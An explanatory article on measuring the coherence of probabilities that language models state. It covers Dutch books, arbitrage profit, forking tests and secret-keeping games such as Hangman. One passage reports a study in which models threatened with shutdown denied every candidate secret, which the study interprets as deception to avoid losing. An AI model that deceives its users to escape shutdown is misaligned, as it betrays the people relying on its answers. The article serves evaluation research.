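# Recovering a coherent set of probabilities from systems that compute them only when asked

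## What a belief state is, and what a language model computes

In statistics and decision theory, a belief state is a complete and consistent set of probabilities for everything a forecaster might be uncertain about. A forecaster with a belief state who puts the chance of rain at 30% also puts the chance of no rain at 70%, whether or not anyone asks. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, has no obvious place where it stores such a set. It is a network that continues text, and it computes a probability when someone asks for one. A user can collect thousands of probabilities this way, but nothing guarantees that they are consistent. If they aren't, it is unclear whether anyone can recover a single consistent set from them.

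People already rely on these probabilities. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, and names conditional forecasts, which estimate how one event would change the chance of another, as a remaining challenge. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, ten professionals finished only 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots, a margin well within chance according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Someone who plans around forecasts rarely uses just one. A firm might ask about a recession, about a rate cut, and about both together, and if the three answers contradict each other, its plan depends on which it happened to use.

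If the model believes anything, an answer that changes with the wording of the question is a poor candidate for what it believes. The beliefs people report also depend on how they are asked, as a speaker points out in Jessica's satirical blog dialogue *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*.

### Events, atoms and coherence

An event is something that will turn out true or false. Take two: R, "it rains tomorrow", and L, "the eight o'clock train is late". Between them they can tell apart four finest outcomes, which probability theorists call atoms. A joint distribution gives every atom a probability, and the probabilities sum to 1. Here is one of the many possible joint distributions for R and L:

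| | Train late | Train on time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| No rain | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Total | 0.35 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

Every other probability follows by adding and dividing. The conditional probability of a late train given rain is the probability of both divided by the probability of rain, 0.20 / 0.30, or about 0.67. Much of the mathematics is easier in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), because updating on evidence then becomes addition. The log-odds of a late train are ln(0.35 / 0.65) = −0.62, and given rain they rise by 1.31 to ln(2) = 0.69. The rise is the natural logarithm of 3.7, because rain is 3.7 times as probable when the train is late as when it is on time.

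With n events there can be 2ⁿ atoms, so twenty events can give more than a million, and no forecaster writes them all down. An observer gets only a handful of stated probabilities. They are coherent if at least one joint distribution could produce all of them, and more than one may fit. For example, the answers 0.30 for R and 0.35 for L are coherent, but they allow the probability of rain and a late train together to be anywhere between 0 and 0.30. If the forecaster also answers 0.70 for "R or L", no joint distribution fits, because the probability that at least one of two events happens cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities, which here is 0.65.

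The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti recast this in terms of bets. Each stated probability is the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens, and a bettor can buy or sell tickets at those prices. De Finetti proved that the stated probabilities for a finite set of events are coherent exactly when no set of bets at those prices guarantees the bettor a profit. (His theorem about exchangeable observations, also called de Finetti's theorem, is a different result.) In the example, the bettor buys a ticket on R for 0.30 and one on L for 0.35, and sells one on "R or L" for 0.70, for a gain of 0.05. The bettor keeps at least that much whatever happens. If neither event happens, no ticket pays. If exactly one happens, the bettor collects 1 and pays out 1. If both happen, the bettor collects 2 and pays out 1.

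Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and they disagree about what it proves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that an incoherent agent can refuse to bet, and that a careless opponent might take the losing side. For a language model, the bets are best read as a diagnostic. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) scores incoherence by the arbitrage profit, which is the guaranteed gain per unit staked, with no money changing hands. The paper also stresses that coherence does not imply accuracy, since a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

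### How a language model gets a distribution over strings

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program then draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it draws a special token that marks the end. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw.

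The chain rule of probability turns these steps into a probability for a whole string. If x is the starting text and w₁ … wₙ are the tokens that follow, the last of them the end marker, then

P(w₁ … wₙ | x) = P(w₁ | x) × P(w₂ | x, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | x, w₁ … wₙ₋₁).

Suppose a language model assigns the token "rain" probability 0.4 after "Tomorrow it will", and then assigns the end marker probability 0.5. The finished continuation "rain" has probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. The token probabilities sum to 1 at each step, so the probabilities of all finished continuations also sum to 1, provided the text is certain to end eventually.

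That proviso can fail. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) gives a toy model that writes "a" with probability 0.7, stops with probability 0.1, and otherwise writes "b", after which it can never stop. Its finished strings have a total probability of 0.1 / (1 − 0.7), or one third. The other two thirds goes to text that never ends. The same paper proves that language models built on the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current ones, give endless text a total probability of zero. So from a fixed starting text, such a language model has a proper joint distribution, like the rain table, except that its atoms are strings.

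Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested whether networks trained on the same text in different token orders learn the same distribution. They proved that a true joint distribution gives a text the same probability whichever order one multiplies its tokens' conditional probabilities in. They then trained 27 small models (GPT-2, a 2019 design) from scratch on neuroscience papers, with the tokens in forward, backward or scrambled order. The forward and backward models agreed closely, with correlations above 0.99, but the forward models fitted the text slightly better and the gap grew with model size. The scrambled models were far from both. Each network is coherent over strings by itself, because the chain rule guarantees that it defines a distribution, but the disagreement between networks trained on the same data shows that this distribution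 need not be the right one.

A language model can define a proper probability distribution over strings and still give incoherent forecasts. "Will it rain tomorrow?" and "Will it stay dry tomorrow?" are different starting texts, and a distribution over strings puts no constraint between what follows one and what follows the other. The model can give probability 0.99 to the reply "30%" after the question about rain and 0.99 to the reply "80%" after the question about dry weather, even though the two forecasts should add up to 100%.

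### Writing it, answering "yes", and stating a number

At least three numbers could serve as a language model's probability for an event: the chance that it writes a sentence asserting the event, the chance that it answers "yes" when asked about the event, and the number it writes when asked how likely the event is. People often treat them as interchangeable.

The probability that a language model writes a sentence mostly reflects how people write. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, cite evidence that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Many sentences can also describe the same event. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, imagines a prompt about a patient after which "urgent review" has probability 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15.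 Rewording the prompt with the same information changes these to 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase changes, but adding up the synonyms still gives 0.60 for the urgent meaning. Dixon treats this total as a measurement that must be calibrated against an independent standard before it can be used as the probability that the case is urgent. In the example, calibration changes it to 0.51.

Asking a yes-or-no question looks more direct. *Are language models rational?* (2024) proposes measuring the strength of a model's belief in a claim by the token probability of "yes" after "Is it the case that …?". *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) objects that singling out "yes" is arbitrary, because other tokens affirm the claim just as well. Summing the probabilities of all the affirmative tokens would answer that objection, but Wagner and Abend raise one that is harder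 to answer. They point out that replying to a question means choosing an answer, and the probability of giving the best answer need not match the probability that it is true. Someone who wants to be right about a coin that lands heads 60% of the time should call heads every time. Training that rewards good answers therefore pushes the probability of the token "heads" towards 1, which is not an estimate of the coin's chance of landing heads.

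The experiments in *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster 2026) fit this account well. Foster told models to pick one of two letters with a prescribed probability, from 1/100 to 99/100. Whenever the two probabilities differed, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash picked the likelier letter every time, and GPT-6 Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 replies. With a random-number tool, the same three models came within about 3 percentage points of the prescribed frequencies on average, close to what sampling error alone would produce. So the models could use the probability in the prompt, but without the tool they did not pick the letters at the prescribed frequencies.

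Best-guessing cannot fully explain a model's next-token probabilities, though. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (*Sample What You Say*, 2026) described to a small model (Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct) a coin that lands heads with probability 0.005 and asked for a toss. The model gave "Heads" a next-token probability of 0.678, which matches neither the coin's probability nor the sensible guess, tails. In separate tests, the same model correctly named the type and parameters of a described distribution at least 90% of the time for five of six common families.

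The token probability also depends heavily on the text before the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) took answers from five open models on four sets of questions and changed only the text before each answer. The average probability per answer token was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which also asked for a confidence. Some rise is expected, since a model tends to favor an answer in the context where it wrote it. But the ranking of the answers also changed, and the chance that a right answer scored above a wrong one rose from 0.568 to 0.757. Rescaling the scores would not change their ranking, so there is no fixed conversion from one reading to the other.

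That leaves the written number, or verbalized probability. Wagner and Abend favor it because, when a question asks for a probability, the best answer is the probability itself. They concede that the numbers models write are often poorly calibrated. The written number is also still text, subject to the gap between "30%" and "80%" above. Random sampling seems to be a minor cause of any contradictions, at least in the model where Andrews and Sarkar checked it. They asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, for probabilities about stock returns five times each. All five answers were identical in 95% of cases, but the answers were still incoherent.

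### Stored, recomputed alike, or dependent on the question

When a language model writes a probability, it might be reading out a stored value. It might instead have no stored value but compute the same one each time, however the question is worded. Or the value it computes might depend on the wording, in which case there is no single number to find because each wording has its own.

A system that computes its answers only when asked can still be coherent. A pocket calculator has no stored entry for 17 × 24, but it computes 408 when someone presses the keys, gets 408 again for 24 × 17, and gives 24 for 408 / 17. Its answers are consistent because one procedure produces them all. The same holds for probabilities. A short program can store a single number, 0.3, as the chance of heads, and answer any question about twenty independent tosses. It puts the chance of no heads at 0.7²⁰, about 0.0008,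 and the chance of at least one head at 0.9992. The program stores none of the 1,048,576 atoms behind those answers, yet no bettor could make a Dutch book against it.

Storing probabilities does not make them coherent. A lookup table that lists 0.30 for "rain" and 0.80 for "no rain" always gives the same answers, but a bettor can profit from them whether or not it rains.

The concern for a user is that a model's answers may depend on how the question is worded, and there is some direct evidence that they do. When Andrews and Sarkar added a line to each stock question saying that the person asking had had coffee that morning, the answers became significantly less coherent. The arbitrage profit would not have changed unless the note had changed at least some of the answers. This does not show whether the model computes a different probability for each wording or computes the same one and distorts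 it when producing the answer.

Asking a model the same question in enough different wordings can show whether the probability it gives depends on the wording. If it does not, finding out whether the model stores that probability or recomputes it each time requires looking inside the network, because the answers would be the same either way. This difference hardly matters to someone who only wants usable forecasts.

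## Testing whether a fixed state lies behind the answers

Games in which one player keeps a secret are a convenient starting point because the fixed state would be the secret itself. If the host in Hangman has chosen the word "planet", every answer should follow from that word.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) described a simple version of the test in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. A person plays Twenty Questions with a chatbot, gives up, asks what the object was, and then regenerates the reply. They argued that the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits its earlier answers, which could not happen if it had settled on one at the start.

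### An impossibility theorem, and a gap in it

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, offer a proof that such failures are unavoidable. They define a public-only chat agent as one whose replies depend on nothing but the visible conversation and chance. If H is the conversation so far and x is the user's newest message, the agent draws its reply from a distribution π(· | H, x). The agent must choose a secret s from a set D and answer by a fixed rule R(s, H, x). In Hangman, the rule gives the positions of the guessed letter in the word. The theorem concerns two properties:

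- *Hidden-state consistency*: for some fixed s in D, every reply equals R(s, H, x).
- *Public underdetermination*: until the rules of the game pin the secret down, at least one other secret still fits the conversation.

According to the theorem, no public-only agent can guarantee both. Suppose the conversation so far leaves "cat" and "cot" possible, and the user guesses the letter A. The agent must show an A in the middle if the secret is "cat" and say there is no A if it is "cot". But the agent sees the same H and x in both cases, so its reply has the same distribution, and one distribution cannot give probability 1 to two different replies.

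An agent that plays every game as if the secret were "cat" seems to do what the theorem rules out. It uses only the visible conversation, yet it has hidden-state consistency because all its replies follow from one fixed word. It also has public underdetermination, because "cot" and "dog" still fit after it has shown three blanks and denied the letter E.

The proof fails at the step that assumes the same conversation could happen with "cot" as the true secret, because with this agent it never does. The definition of consistency requires the replies to fit *some* fixed secret, but the proof is valid only if they fit *every* secret that is still possible.

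The theorem can be repaired by assuming that the secret is random and that, after some conversation H, at least two secrets still have positive probability and call for different replies to x. The agent's reply depends only on H, x and fresh randomness, so it carries no further information about the secret and must sometimes be wrong. This argument requires the secret to vary while the transcript stays the same, so an agent can escape it by making the secret a function of the transcript, for instance by always using the same word or by computing one from the wording of the opening message. Shanahan and colleagues mention in a footnote that the agent could also escape by writing the object into the visible dialogue in code.

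A network's stored activations can't preserve a random choice that isn't in the text. While a language model generates text, the system caches intermediate results for every token to avoid recomputing them. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) explain in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* that, with the weights fixed, the cached values are a deterministic function of the tokens so far. Chance enters only when the program draws a token, and that token becomes part of the text. If the network computes "cat" from the opening message, the cache may well contain a trace of "cat", but the network would compute the same thing again if someone wiped the cache.

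Hidden reasoning is different because it consists of sampled tokens that the user does not see. Many chat systems discard it after each turn, but Kocakir and Ugurdag note that newer Claude models keep it by default and that OpenAI lets developers keep it. The theorem therefore does not cover every current system.

### Forking the conversation

Baldelli and colleagues had a program play four turns of a game with a model, then copied the conversation into separate branches. In one branch they asked the model to reveal its secret. In the others they asked whether the secret was a particular word. They used five candidate words that all fit the conversation, including the revealed word. A model passed if it confirmed the revealed word and rejected the other four. In a second game, the model played a patient with a hidden disease. They tested four open models and ran 50 games for each combination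 of game, method and model. The table gives the lowest and highest pass rates among the four models.

| Method | Hangman | Hidden disease |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| Four existing memory systems | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| Model that keeps all its hidden reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| Model with private notes, rewritten after every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

For comparison, a host with no secret would pass about 8% of the time. If five words remain possible, it picks one at random in each branch and answers accordingly, so it confirms the revealed word with probability 0.2 and rejects the other four with probability 0.8⁴ = 0.41. The plain models did about this well in Hangman. The memory systems mostly did no better, because they store and retrieve what was in the conversation, which never included the secret. The 18% for private notes comes from Qwen3-32B, which tended to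 reveal the disease during the conversation, and this counts as a failure.

A failed fork does not prove that the model has no secret. GPT-OSS-20B usually failed by denying every candidate, which Baldelli and colleagues took as a sign that it had no secret to confirm. *Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) interprets the same pattern as deception. In its version of Twenty Questions, models had to write their chosen object in a field of every reply, so the choice was in the text. With neutral instructions, none of the three models tested denied every candidate. When the prompt threatened the model with shutdown if it lost, Gemini 2.5 Flash denied every candidate in 27% of games and Qwen3-235B in 42%, while GPT-4o still never did. The threat clearly changed the answers, but the models filled in the object field again in each branch, so some may have switched objects instead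 of denying the one they had.

Passing a fork doesn't prove that anything is stored, since an agent that always plays "cat" passes every time. Real models also favor certain words. GPT-OSS-120B most often revealed "planet", and GPT-OSS-20B most often revealed "python". If models reliably recomputed their favorite word from the opening message, they would pass without any memory, but they mostly fail.

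One reason may be that later turns disturb the computation. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026; not the team that compared token orders) gave models ten candidates and asked after every turn, in a side branch, which one they had chosen. They set the temperature to 0 where they could, to remove random variation. GPT-4o still changed its choice on 43% of turns when the candidates were numbers, even though a judge model found no contradiction in its public answers. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-14B to keep its side-branch answers close to its first one. Changes fell from 37% of turns to 14%, but its public answers still contained contradictions in every game. A model can therefore report the same choice steadily without that choice having much influence on its other answers.

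### Looking for contradictions

Someone who cannot fork a conversation can still check whether any secret fits all the answers. Kocakir and Ugurdag did this with Bulls and Cows, in which the host picks a five-digit number with no repeated digits. For each guess, the host says how many digits are in the right place and how many are in the number but in the wrong place. There are only 27,216 possible numbers, so a program can list those that still fit after each answer and always guess one of them.

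On 26 November 2026 they played five games against ChatGPT Voice. In each game it announced that it had picked a number, but between the fourth and seventh turns its answers reached a point where no number could fit them all. In one game, only 73685 fit its first six answers. The program guessed 73685, and ChatGPT replied that two digits were in the right place. When asked for its number at the end, ChatGPT gave one that contradicted at least four of its own answers in each of four games, and in the other game it said it had forgotten.

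The sample is only five games from one account, but the pattern is hard to explain if ChatGPT had a fixed number and scored guesses against it correctly. The researchers also simulated hosts that stayed consistent with their earlier answers on only some turns. The simulated host that best matched ChatGPT was consistent on about 30% of turns, but any rate up to 60% was compatible with the data.

We cannot tell from the contradictions whether the number was missing or the scoring was bad. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, have evidence that bad scoring matters a lot. They asked GPT-4o to think of an object and then asked it up to 250 questions, such as whether the object was heavier than an elephant. It reached the end without contradicting itself in 13.5% of games. When they told it the object at every step and supplied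 the correct rankings by weight, size and so on, the figure rose only to 27.5%. They take the improvement as confirmation that the main bottleneck is keeping the object in mind. That seems too strong, because nearly three quarters of the games failed even when there was nothing left to remember, so faulty comparisons must explain a large share of the contradictions.

A host can also avoid contradictions without having a secret. Kocakir and Ugurdag describe a host that, before each answer, picks a random number from those that fit its earlier answers and scores the guess against it. Its games have the same distribution as those of an honest host who picked at random at the start, and in simulation both lasted 5.92 guesses on average. Ordinary play can't distinguish the two hosts, however many games are played, but forking a game can, because the host without a secret will reveal different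 numbers in different branches.

Huang and colleagues' number-guessing experiment comes close to forking. They told a model to think of a number from 1 to 10, and then asked in separate copies of the conversation whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on. If the model fixes the number before the question and answers honestly, the probability of "yes" to each question is the probability that it chose that number, so

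P("yes" to 1) + P("yes" to 2) + … + P("yes" to 10) = 1.

They asked each question 200 times. For 11 of the 17 models, most from 2024 and early 2025, the total was below 0.05 because the models nearly always answered "no". A plausible explanation is that any single guess is probably wrong, so "no" is the likely continuation.

A total of 1 is weak evidence of a fixed number, since a host that says "yes" to each question one time in ten would also average 1 over ten numbers. One version of GPT-4o came much closer to 1, with a total of 1.085, but its total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20. A fixed number would give 1 in every case. At a temperature of 0.1, its total for the numbers 1 to 10 was 0.985, with 0.895 of that coming from the number 7, which is close to the result for an agent that always plays the same secret.

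### What carries over to beliefs about the world

Whatever a model learned about rain and trains is in its weights, which are the same in every conversation, so it does not pick its view of tomorrow's weather at random when a conversation starts. In this respect a belief is like the fixed secret of the agent that always plays "cat", which is the case the theorem does not cover. Training can also put a secret in the weights on purpose. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes models that researchers fine-tuned to give hints about one particular word without ever writing it, and such a model needs no private notes. The impossibility theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a language model cannot have stable beliefs about the world.

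The games can also make a system look less coherent than it is. The Bulls and Cows host that picks a new number before every answer has no secret, but it has a perfectly coherent probability distribution, in which every number that fits the earlier answers is equally likely. That would be ideal for a forecaster. Similarly, a model that fails at Hangman has not committed to one word, but it may still have a stable distribution over words.

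So the forking method also works for probabilities. A tester would ask for the probability of rain in one branch, of a late train in another and of both in a third, then check whether one joint distribution fits the answers, rather than whether every branch gives the same secret. Before asking, the tester could also add text that has no bearing on either event, which should not change the probabilities.

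### Predicting the tokens in another order

Token order allows a different kind of test, because the correct result is known exactly. Luo and colleagues proved that the order in which a text's tokens are predicted makes no difference to the text's probability, and the rain table shows why. The probability of rain and a late train is 0.30 × 0.67 = 0.20 if we start with rain, and 0.35 × 0.57 = 0.20 if we start with the train.

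For longer texts, every conditional probability is a ratio:

P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) = P(w₁, w₂, w₃) / P(w₁, w₂).

When we multiply these ratios, each denominator cancels the numerator before it. This leaves only the joint probability of all the tokens, which doesn't depend on the order in which we take them.

In the GPT-2 models that Luo and colleagues trained, the standardized difference in fit between the forward and backward versions rose from 0.19 at 124 million parameters to 0.67 at 774 million. The scrambled versions differed from both by more than 2. The researchers traced the differences to attention, which determines how much weight a network gives to earlier tokens. The forward and backward versions gave more weight to the nearest and most distant tokens, while the scrambled versions showed a different pattern.

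These differences between separately trained networks may only reflect how hard each order is to learn. *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model* (2025) notes that the lowest achievable loss is the same for every order, but reports that a network trained on random orders learned more slowly at first than one trained left to right.

Masked diffusion models, which write by filling in blanks in any order, allow the test inside a single network. Turok, Schiff and colleagues (2026) point out in *DUEL* that the same network defines a different distribution over texts for each rule that chooses the next blank. Their perplexity measurements give a rough idea of the size of the effect. Perplexity is 1 divided by the typical probability per token. On Wikipedia text, an 8-billion-parameter model called LLaDA had a perplexity of 14.50 when it filled the blanks it was most confident about first within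 each block, and 15.29 when log-probabilities were averaged over random orders. These correspond to typical token probabilities of 0.069 and 0.065. The two would be equal if every order gave each text the same probability, so this network is incoherent, but only mildly by this measure.

None of this says much about forecasts, since two questions about the same weather are still two different starting texts.

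### Keeping a belief as the context grows

For users, it is more practical to ask whether the model still holds the same belief after a longer conversation. The model may be right to change its answer. In *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) distinguish information that should change a belief from information that should not. They count failures to keep a belief, to update it and to isolate it from irrelevant material, and report that training reduced these failures by 70.9%.

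Asking the same question many times is a poor substitute for varying the context. In *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026), Xu, Zhao and colleagues found that even when a model answers a factual question identically every time, mild interference from the surrounding text can change its answer.

Another problem with ordinary test questions is that a model may give the same answer before and after text is added to the context simply because it can solve the question both times. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using multiple-choice questions in which any option the model picks is correct. Ability then doesn't determine the answer, so the test can focus on whether the model's belief stays the same as the context grows. Greater size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematical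 text did, but the models with that training also made more logical errors. This fits the Qwen result above, in which the model's stated choice became steadier while its public answers still contradicted each other.

If the only added text is the model's own sampled answers, probability theory gives a stricter requirement, the martingale property. *From Drift to Coherence* tests for this property.

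| Test | What a failure shows | What a pass shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for contradictions within one conversation | The answers do not all follow from one secret, correctly applied | At least one secret fits every answer | After a failure, whether the secret was missing or the model made mistakes; after a pass, whether there was a secret at all |
| Ask about every possible secret in separate copies and add up the "yes" rates | The model did not fix a secret before the question, or did not answer honestly | The total is compatible with a fixed secret | Whether the model merely says "yes" at the right rate |
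| Fork a conversation and ask about several candidates | The model has no fixed secret, or denies it | The transcript leads to the same secret in every branch | Whether the model stores the secret or recomputes it |
| Ask for the secret in a side branch after every turn | The reported secret changes as the conversation grows | The report is stable | Whether the model's other answers follow from it |
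| Compute a text's probability in different token orders within one network | The network's conditional probabilities do not fit one distribution over texts | For the texts and orders tried, one distribution may fit | Whether forecasts about events are coherent |
| Add irrelevant text and ask again | The answer depends on text that should not matter | The answer withstands the additions tried | Whether other additions would change it, and whether the stable answers fit together, since even identical repeated answers can be incoherent |

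## Measuring how far a set of answers is from any distribution

Some contradictions between answers are worse than others, so it helps to measure them. Suppose two rival firms may each launch a product this year. From here on, L stands for a launch by the first firm and C for a launch by its competitor. Someone asks a model four questions and gets these answers:

P(L) = 0.60, P(C) = 0.50, P(L and C) = 0.20, P(L or C) = 0.80.

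Each number looks reasonable by itself. But adding P(L) to P(C) double-counts the case where both firms launch, so the first three answers imply that the probability of at least one launch is 0.60 + 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.90. Any three of the four answers fit some joint distribution, but all four together do not. The answers alone therefore aren't enough to identify which one is wrong, and a good measure of incoherence shouldn't require identifying it.

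### The most a bettor can guarantee

Two events give four atoms. In the table, 1 means that the event happens in that atom.

| Event | Stated probability | Both launch | Only L | Only C | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| L and C | 0.20 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L or C | 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Andrews and Sarkar compute the arbitrage profit from a table like this one. Write Mᵢⱼ for the entry in row i and column j, pᵢ for the stated probability, and bᵢ for the number of tickets the bettor buys on event i, with a negative number for tickets sold. If atom j turns out to be true, the bettor gains bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) on event i. The bettor chooses the stakes that make the worst total as large as possible:

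arbitrage profit = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Without the limit on total stakes, the bettor could double the profit by doubling every bet.

This is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve routinely. If t is the guaranteed gain, the program makes t as large as possible subject to one inequality per atom:

- Both launch: 0.40 b₁ + 0.50 b₂ + 0.80 b₃ + 0.20 b₄ ≥ t
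- Only L: 0.40 b₁ − 0.50 b₂ − 0.20 b₃ + 0.20 b₄ ≥ t
- Only C: −0.60 b₁ + 0.50 b₂ − 0.20 b₃ + 0.20 b₄ ≥ t
- Neither: −0.60 b₁ − 0.50 b₂ − 0.20 b₃ − 0.80 b₄ ≥ t

The best bet stakes a quarter on each event, selling the tickets on L and on C and buying those on "L and C" and "L or C". The bettor receives (0.60 + 0.50) / 4 = 0.275 and pays (0.20 + 0.80) / 4 = 0.250. The difference of 0.025 is the arbitrage profit, because the payouts cancel in every outcome. If both firms launch, the bettor collects on two tickets and pays out on two. If only one firm launches, the bettor pays out on that firm's ticket and collects on "L or C". If neither launches, no ticket pays.

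The bets on rain and the late train gained 0.05, but they used three whole tickets, so their profit per unit staked was only 0.017.

### Why the profit is also a distance

If we spread the changes as evenly as possible, the largest change that any one answer needs is the same 0.025. In the model's answers, P(L) + P(C) is 1.10 and P(L and C) + P(L or C) is 1.00, a gap of 0.10. Lowering each of the first two answers by 0.025 and raising each of the other two by 0.025 brings both sums to 1.05. Smaller changes wouldn't be enough, because four changes of less than 0.025 each add up to less than 0.10.

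Andrews and Sarkar prove that the two quantities are always equal. For any fixed set of bets, the worst atom is as bad for the bettor as the worst joint distribution over atoms, because an average of gains is never below the lowest gain. So we can treat the bettor's opponent as picking a joint distribution π. If π gives event i the probability qᵢ, the bettor's expected gain is Σᵢ bᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ).

This expression is linear in the bets and linear in π, so the minimax theorem of game theory applies: the result is the same whichever player moves first. Let the opponent move first. The bettor then does best by putting the whole stake on the event with the widest gap between qᵢ and pᵢ, and gains exactly that gap. Knowing this, the opponent picks the distribution that makes the widest gap as small as possible. Therefore

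arbitrage profit = min over π of [ max over i of |qᵢ − pᵢ| ].

Users will probably find this reading more helpful. An arbitrage profit of 0.025 means that some coherent forecaster is within 2.5 percentage points of the model on every question. There may be several such forecasters, and choosing the best correction is a separate problem.

The measure depends only on the widest gap. If someone adds a batch of questions about the weather, logically unrelated to the product launches, the profit on both batches together is the larger of the two profits, not their sum. It also doesn't measure harm. *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* (2022) argues that the amount a bettor can win is a poor indicator of how well a set of probabilities guides action.

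### Checking one identity at a time

Many tests skip the linear program and check a few rules that every distribution obeys. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used ten of them. Here are five, applied to the product launches:

| Check | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Complement | P(L) + P(not L) = 1 | Not asked |
| Total probability | P(L) = P(C) P(L given C) + P(not C) P(L given not C) | Not asked |
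| Range for "and" | P(L) + P(C) − 1 ≤ P(L and C) ≤ the smaller of P(L) and P(C) | 0.10 ≤ 0.20 ≤ 0.50, passes |
| Range for "or" | The larger of P(L) and P(C) ≤ P(L or C) ≤ P(L) + P(C) | 0.60 ≤ 0.80 ≤ 1.10, passes |
| Sum of "and" and "or" | P(L) + P(C) = P(L and C) + P(L or C) | 1.10 against 1.00, fails |

A tester who ran only the two range checks would find nothing wrong, but the linear program detects any incoherence in the answers. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that de Finetti's theorem holds in both directions, so a set of answers with no arbitrage profit can't fail any other coherence test on the same data.

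Adjusting answers to satisfy individual checks is also a poor way to repair them. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that did this for a chosen set of checks. It improved on those checks but not on held-out ones, and its forecasts did not become more accurate.

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) shows how the same bias can produce a small error in one check and a large error in another. The paper tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, on 160 items that each had exactly one correct label out of three. Jev's probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" missed a total of 1 by 0.064 on average, but its separate probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14. It gave a single label 0.380 on average, whereas coherent answers must average one third. That excess of 0.047 counts once in the first check and three times in the second.

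Probabilities near 0 and 1 raise a different problem. Suppose one model gives an event and its opposite 0.50 and 0.60, and another gives 0.89 and 0.01. Both totals miss 1 by 0.10, so both have an arbitrage profit of 0.05, but the second model calls something nearly impossible that its other answer puts at 11%. Paleka and colleagues therefore let the bettor trade with a market maker whose payments depend on the logarithms of the prices. For stated probabilities x and y of an event and its opposite, the guaranteed profit becomes

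−2 ln( √(x(1 − y)) + √((1 − x)y) ),

which is 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second. They allow for some noise by counting a violation only from 0.01 upwards. The four answers about the product launches score about 0.006 by their definition, so they would pass.

A log-odds residual is simpler. It is the log-odds of a stated answer minus the log-odds of the value that the other answers imply. For "L or C" this gives ln(0.80 / 0.20) − ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 1.39 − 2.20 = −0.81. If we check P(L and C) instead, the other answers imply 0.30 and the residual is −0.54. Checking either P(L) or P(C) gives +0.41. The same incoherence gives a different residual depending on which answer the tester checks, so residuals are comparable only when every test checks the same kind of answer.

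Log-odds are also infinite at probabilities of 0 and 1, so testers have to cut off extreme answers, and their choice of cutoff affects the result. When Li and colleagues compared Jev with an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, moving the cutoffs from 0.01 and 0.99 to 0.05 and 0.95 reduced the difference between the two models from 1.74 to 1.24.

### When every pair fits but the whole does not

Checking every pair of events can still miss a contradiction. Suppose a model assigns each of three coins a 0.5 probability of heads, and assigns probability 1 to any two of them landing on different sides. For any two coins, these answers fit a joint distribution in which heads-tails and tails-heads each have probability 0.5. The distributions for different pairs also agree about any coin they share. But at least two of the three coins must land on the same side, so no joint distribution over all three fits the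 answers.

A bettor can sell a third of a ticket on each of the three claims that two of the coins will differ. Each full ticket is priced at 1, so the bettor collects 1 in total. At most two of the claims can be true, so the bettor pays out at most two thirds and is guaranteed a profit of at least one third. That is a large profit given that any two of the answers are consistent with each other. *On random classical marginal problems with applications to quantum information theory* (2024) makes the same point with a triangle of three fair two-valued variables.

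*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) derives exact coherence conditions for a pair of statements, but warns that meeting them for each pair doesn't establish a single joint distribution over everything the model believes.

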